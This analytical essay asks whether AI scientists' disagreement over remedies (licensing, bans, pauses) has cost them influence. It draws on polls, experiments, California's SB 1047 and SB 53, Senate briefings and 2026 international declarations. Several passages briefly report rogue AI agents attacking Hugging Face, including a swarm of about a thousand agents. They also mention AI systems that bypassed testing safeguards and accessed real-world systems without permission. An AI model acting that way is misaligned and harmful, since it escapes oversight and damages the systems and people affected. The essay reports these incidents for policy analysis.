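The third row best matches the AI dispute, because Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares have radical aims but pursue them with books, interviews and draft treaties. Its result is consistent with a small benefit to people who ask for licences. There is no sign of the harm that MacAskill suspected, although the reaction of the one rich donor in his story may matter more than the average reaction of thousands of readers.

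Radical aims greatly reduced support for the radicals themselves. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was more than a standard deviation lower when it wanted to end all use of animals for food than when it wanted better conditions on farms.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made people more likely to contrast the groups, because they read about one straight after the other. With more time in between, people might lump the two groups together. The moderate group in the study also never criticised the radical one, whereas Amodei openly rejects a halt.

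Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran similar experiments in *The Radical Flank*, on a British campaign over university catering (485 people) and an American one against fracking (455). In the first, a radical group raised support for the moderates. In the second, its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Both experiments varied tactics, not aims, so Simpson and colleagues' result on aims still rests on two experiments.

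### What people tell pollsters about AI

Polls about AI catastrophe cover either the danger or a remedy, and campaigners sometimes treat the two as interchangeable. Most of these figures come from Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute. The figures on extinction as a global priority come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Who asked | What people said | Share |
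|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| YouGov, 2023 | they are at least somewhat concerned that AI will cause human extinction | 43% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 (1,001 US voters) | reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 (273 students) | the same statement | about 40% |
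| a poll cited from the Future of Life Institute | they support a six-month pause | about 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |

The first four rows of the table are about the danger and the last two are about a remedy. The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked only about risk and came more than two years before the 64 percent figure, so it can't corroborate that figure, although Roussel and colleagues write that it does. The only figures for a pause or a ban come from the organisation that campaigned for both, and the AI Policy Institute also campaigns for stricter rules. Their polls aren't necessarily wrong, but sponsors choose the questions.

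The wording of the 2025 question matters because few people would say that a company should build something before it is safe. Someone who wants licences can give the same answer as someone who wants a ban, and the 64 percent in the institute's summary also includes people who think superintelligence should never exist. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, the figure therefore doesn't distinguish between these positions.

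The poll suggests that a conditional prohibition is less like Wilson's nuclear plants than one might expect, since most Americans seem to like the idea. But in these questions, the pollsters didn't tell people that the experts disagree or ask them to choose between a ban and something milder.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The two of them surveyed the audience before and after, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people.

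They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, which is too few to mean much. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority started at 93 percent, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96 percent.

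These people had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of those who came are missing from the results. There was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write up the findings. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, even though their answers were anonymous.

The audience became more worried on average despite the counterarguments. But Kestin was raising doubts about the diagnosis, and there was no comparison event without him, so his effect is unknown. The survey also didn't include a question about whether people wanted the worldwide halt that Soares was there to promote.

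### The missing experiment

None of these experiments presented the same warning from several scientists and varied only whether they agreed on the remedy. Beall and colleagues kept the warning the same but used only one scientist. Simpson and colleagues used two groups with different aims, but the groups were activists rather than scientists and never argued with each other.

A better experiment would use two invented AI scientists with equally strong credentials. Each participant would read one of six versions:

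| Version | What the scientists say |
|---|---|
| 1 | both warn of catastrophe and ask for nothing |
| 2 | both give the warning and ask for licences |
| 3 | both give the warning and ask for a ban |
| 4 | both give the warning; one asks for licences and the other for a ban, and each says the other's remedy would help too |
| 5 | the same as version 4, but each says the other's remedy would fail |
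| 6 | one gives the warning and the other denies the danger |

Participants would then say how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they trust the two scientists and AI scientists in general, whether the government should act, and which remedies they support.

Versions 2 and 3 are meant to avoid the problem with Kotcher's nuclear plants. If people dislike bans, version 5 will do worse than version 2 even if disagreement does no harm, so researchers should compare version 5 with the average of versions 2 and 3. Version 4 would show whether any damage comes from hearing two remedies or from hearing experts attack each other's remedies. Version 6 provides a benchmark, because earlier experiments suggest that a dispute about facts does some harm.

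If version 5 lowered only the support for each remedy, the scientists would struggle to persuade people to back a remedy, but people would still believe their warning. If it also lowered trust or made catastrophe seem less likely, the dispute would be weakening belief in the warning, the one thing the scientists agree on.

The experiment would need about 1,090 people for each version, or some 6,500 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the size Guo and colleagues found. Recruiting that many people online is affordable. Researchers should also question the participants again a few weeks later, in case they forget the details and remember only that the experts squabbled.

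The experiment would be harder to run on officials and legislators' staff, whom the scientists most need to persuade. Officials and staff may know more about how experts argue, and they have to pick a remedy instead of just approving of one. With 200 officials for each version, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or larger, more than twice the effect Guo and colleagues found.

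## Has the disagreement cost these scientists influence since 2023?

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but officials have made decisions about AI since 2023, often after hearing from these scientists. If the dispute over remedies reduces the scientists' influence, those decisions should contain evidence of it. Officials might cite the dispute when they refuse to act, or the scientists might get more of what they ask for when they all ask for the same thing.

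### One bill that Hinton, Bengio and Russell all backed

California's SB 1047 is the best test so far of a united request. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, and its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

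Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a joint letter supporting the bill, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. These scientists prefer different remedies, but they could all support this one.

Other well-known scientists opposed the bill. LeCun, who then worked for Meta, said it rested on an illusory risk of extinction. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who once led Google's deep learning team, wanted laws to control how people use AI, not the technology itself. Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and developers who publish their models. The scientists were therefore divided mainly over how dangerous AI is, since LeCun and Ng reject the warnings of catastrophe and Li has put more weight on AI's present effects on society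 than on extinction.

Amodei's company took the danger seriously but objected to the bill's remedy. In July 2024 it opposed letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Wiener then dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred, and Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The dispute over remedies weakened a bill that Hinton and Bengio wanted, but the changes also won it some support from a leading AI company.

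Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give people a false sense of security. He had also said publicly that he feared a chilling effect on the industry.

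Newsom did not mention any disagreement among the bill's supporters. But he asked Li to help lead a group to advise him on better rules. She was useful to him as Teller was to politicians who wanted the hydrogen bomb, because he could reject the advice of three famous scientists and still say he was listening to science.

A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
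|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | required | required |
| Outside audit | every year | none |
| Ability to shut the model down | required | not required |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | yes | no |
| Reports of serious incidents | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

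For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only above 10^26 FLOP, so the size test can't have been why Newsom vetoed the earlier bill. He had refused to impose its expensive duties. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after insisting on changes that weakened it.

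The three scientists had agreed on a mild request, and California adopted an even milder measure. Governments evidently can weaken a law even when scientists agree on what they want.

The European Union has gone further. In April 2023, several members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter. They rejected some of it as alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and asked for a world summit. Bengio later helped write the safety chapter of the act's code of practice. Companies that sign this chapter agree to assess several severe risks, including loss of control. The act does not cap training compute or forbid superintelligence.

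### Senators hear the warning

In September 2026 the US Senate seemed close to acting on AI safety. On the 10th, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Four days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on what to do, even though OpenAI was backing the talks.

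On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. On his way out, Hinton warned that "perhaps a year" remained to set limits, according to *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026).

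Tegmark campaigns for a prohibition, while Hinton, after the briefing, praised the idea that companies should prove a product safe before selling it. Senators may well have heard both requests there. But the briefing did not ruin the chance of a quick law. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already reported that morning that the time to act before the November elections had almost run out. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

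Sanders did take up the strongest request. A week after the briefing, he and other lawmakers proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a Cabinet seat, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). A permanent ban goes beyond the conditional prohibition that Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed.

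Republicans also wanted to hear about the danger. On 30 September a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley heard testimony from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project. He put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that a swarm of about a thousand agents was behind the attack on Hugging Face, and that automated companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

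### What governments asked for in September

Governments outside the United States agreed on a text more easily. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It began with 20 countries and the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. A day later the number of countries had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and other leaders can still join.

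The leaders write that AI must stay under human control. They mention scientists only once, alongside executives, as warning that development could outpace our ability to manage the risks. They do not cite anyone's proposed remedy, although their own requests are familiar.

| What the leaders want | Who among the scientists wants something similar | What the leaders leave out |
|---|---|---|
| mandatory testing before release | Hinton, Amodei, the London statement | Bengio's check before training |
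| independent evaluators with enough access | Bengio, Hinton, Amodei | any power for evaluators to block a model |
| shared reports of serious incidents | Bengio, Amodei, the October cybersecurity letter | penalties for companies that hide them |
| common standards | the pause letter, the October cybersecurity letter | legal force |
| to explore an international institution that sets standards, enables verification and calls states together when AI crosses a threshold of ability | the draft treaty, the October cybersecurity letter | any power to halt a project |
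| scientific expertise for countries in every region | few of them | |

The call contains no prohibition, compute cap, licence, liability rule or slowdown. At first sight, governments adopted the measures shared by most of the scientists' remedies and not the disputed ones. Krueger would think testing far too weak, but he has no reason to want less of it.

However, the common measures are also the cheapest, so it is hard to tell whether governments chose them because the scientists agreed or because they cost little. Cost and national interest explain two of the leaders' choices better than agreement among scientists does. The leaders left out control over computing power, which is common to all five plans that Barnett and colleagues compared but would be expensive and unpopular with the countries that make and buy chips. They included help for poorer countries, which many governments want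 but few of the scientists have made a main request.

The same explanation fits the exclusion of a ban. Governments would probably have avoided a ban even if Amodei had supported it, because it requires more of them than any other remedy. But his opposition made it easier for them to avoid one without seeming to ignore the experts. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that Stubb told the General Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate.

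### Paris and Bridgetown

France had not signed the September call, but on 9 November it joined five other countries in a separate declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight from those authorities and independent evaluation.

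Support for the Paris Call grew even though AI safety groups disagreed about it. Bengio's group signed it. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the campaign for red lines, said the text was too weak, even though the companies had promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, President Emmanuel Macron told the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a market.

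The United Nations and Barbados hosted that summit together. Guterres asked countries to begin discussing a risk management framework there, and wanted them to develop it within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
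- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can apply these.

Most of this was already in the September call. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres said his aim was not to stop innovation. In September he had called for "responsible pacing", a phrase close to the one Amodei and other company scientists use, but his list for Bridgetown does not include pacing. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to get the framework finished.

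Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted firmer measures. She agreed that a company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. These measures resemble the liability Bengio wants and the switch Russell described to the US Senate. The summit's formal appeal focused instead on money, calling on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

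These texts show that the warning has reached many governments. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But many of those concerns may not have been about catastrophe, and promising to explore an institution or begin discussions commits leaders to very little.

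### The American refusal

The United States matters more than any of these signers, because its companies build most of the leading models. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, it and China signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The previous month President Joe Biden had ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

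At the UN in September 2026, Trump again rejected any international scheme to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said the Justice Department would watch AI closely and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) notes that Amodei and Altman, who lead American companies, were due at the Security Council the next day to ask for the kind of oversight he had rejected.

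The scientists disagreed about remedies both in 2023, when the US government was signing declarations and requiring reports, and in 2025, when it stopped doing so. Their disagreement therefore can't explain the change, but the election of a different president can.

Trump has accepted some cooperation on AI. In November he and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. The same month, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). But neither agreement limits how capable companies can make their models.

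Hinton may have lost more influence with Trump's supporters through his remarks about the president than through any dispute with colleagues. In October he called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon", Constantin reported. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden somewhat reduced the same voters' trust in scientists, and a personal insult seems likely to reduce it at least as much.

### What opponents attack

If disagreement over remedies were a serious weakness, opponents should be quick to point it out, although they also have other good targets, such as companies' motives. Vice-President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that people should ask whether big companies want safety rules for the public's benefit or their own. Later that year David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The table gives the main argument of eleven prominent opponents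 of a safety law, a ban or international control.

| Who | Main argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Li, 2024 | SB 1047 would hurt universities and small companies | remedy |
| Ng, 2024 | laws should control uses, not models | remedy |
| OpenAI, 2024 | the federal government should make such rules, not California | remedy |
| Newsom, 2024 | the size of a model is the wrong test | remedy |
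| American Enterprise Institute, 2025 | stopping alone would help China | remedy |
| Hodak, 2026 | a pause would need a surveillance state | remedy |
| LeCun, 2024 | the risk of extinction is an illusion | diagnosis |
| Huang, 2026 | Hinton's predictions have all been wrong | diagnosis |
| Trump, 2026 | the same people exaggerated climate change | diagnosis |
| Vance, 2025 | big companies may want rules that protect them | motives |
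| Sacks, 2025 | Anthropic spreads fear to gain power over regulation | motives |

Six of the eleven criticize a particular remedy, three dispute the diagnosis, and two attack the motives of people who support regulation. None argues that governments should wait because Hinton, Bengio and Krueger want different things.

These statements are well known, not a random sample, and most discuss only one proposal each, so the speakers had little reason to compare it with others. An official confused by conflicting advice may also do nothing and never say why. The table is therefore better evidence of how opponents argue in public than of why governments fail to act.

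Opponents often treat everyone who warns about AI as a single group. Trump told the General Assembly that "the very same people" who had predicted death from global warming now say "that AI is going to kill us all". Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN climate report Trump seemed to have in mind did not say everyone would die. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) also noted the overwhelming scientific agreement on the human causes of climate change. That agreement did not stop Trump from dismissing climate scientists' warnings, so agreement among AI scientists might not stop him from dismissing theirs.

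If Mowshowitz is right that opponents have used the pause letter in the same way, it does Hinton and Bengio some harm when the public hears too little about their disagreements with people who want a halt.

Someone can reject these scientists' predictions without rejecting everything they propose, as Huang does. In the same September interview in which he dismissed Hinton's predictions, he said that AI companies should not ship a product they cannot control, according to Constantin. That is close to what Hinton asks for, except that Huang did not say who should decide whether a company has control.

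Some people who want governments to act think there is already enough agreement to do so. Rebecca Finlay wrote in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap is "already in our hands". Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that there should not be "sides" on whether people need adequate control over powerful systems. He thinks the interesting debate is about which mechanisms provide that control.

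### Why governments moved in 2026

Bengio, Hinton and Russell had given much the same warning a year earlier, when the campaign for red lines opened with their support during the September 2025 General Assembly. No group of leaders responded then with a text like the one Finland and Norway launched in 2026. The scientists had not become more united in between, so something else must have changed. In the same week of September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown and Krueger asked for an immediate moratorium.

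The break-ins are the most obvious candidate. The leaders who signed the September call mention AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and accessed real-world systems without permission. A UN scientific panel had just published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, warning of a small but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The Security Council invited Hugging Face's chief executive to speak alongside Altman and Amodei. This response fits Haas's view that experts gain influence after a shock. The break-ins also gave Hinton a good answer to people who had dismissed rogue agents as science fiction.

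But a government cannot work out what to do from a shock alone. Some people saw the incidents as ordinary security failures, and a minister who agreed could have asked only for better security. Scientists had spent years explaining why such behaviour might get worse, so leaders had an interpretation ready when the attack came. The incidents probably affected when governments acted more than the scientists did, but the scientists helped shape how governments understood the incidents.

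Company support changed as well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but backed the Senate talks in 2026. The Otago Daily Times' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* reported that American lawmakers sought new rules in September after researchers at Anthropic warned of human extinction. The Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported that Guterres told the Security Council nobody could ignore the concerns of people "on the front lines" of the technology. Executives are harder to accuse of not understanding AI, but easier to accuse of wanting rules that keep out rivals.

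Company support also helps explain which remedies governments chose. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration, but their chief executives had refused to sign the call to prohibit superintelligence. A government that wanted leading companies' public support had to settle for something they would sign. The stalled Senate talks show that company support isn't enough to pass a law.

Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing. Most Americans already saw risks in AI in 2023. Campaigners' later polls may have encouraged Sanders, but they were taken before the summer of 2026 and did not measure opinion in Norway or Kenya. The break-ins may have turned a mild, long-standing worry into one that politicians thought they had to answer. Testing that would require polls that asked identical questions before and after July.

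Rivalry between the United States and China best explains who stayed away. Neither had signed the September call by the day after its launch, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc pointed out. Most of the countries that did sign have no company developing frontier AI, so mandatory testing would require little of them. Their support could be sincere, but the burden would fall mainly on others. Calling for a ban would also have required little of them, at least directly, but they did not do so. They may have feared losing the benefits of AI, or wanted a text that the United States might one day accept. They may also have noticed that the scientists disagree about a ban, but no leader gave that as a reason.
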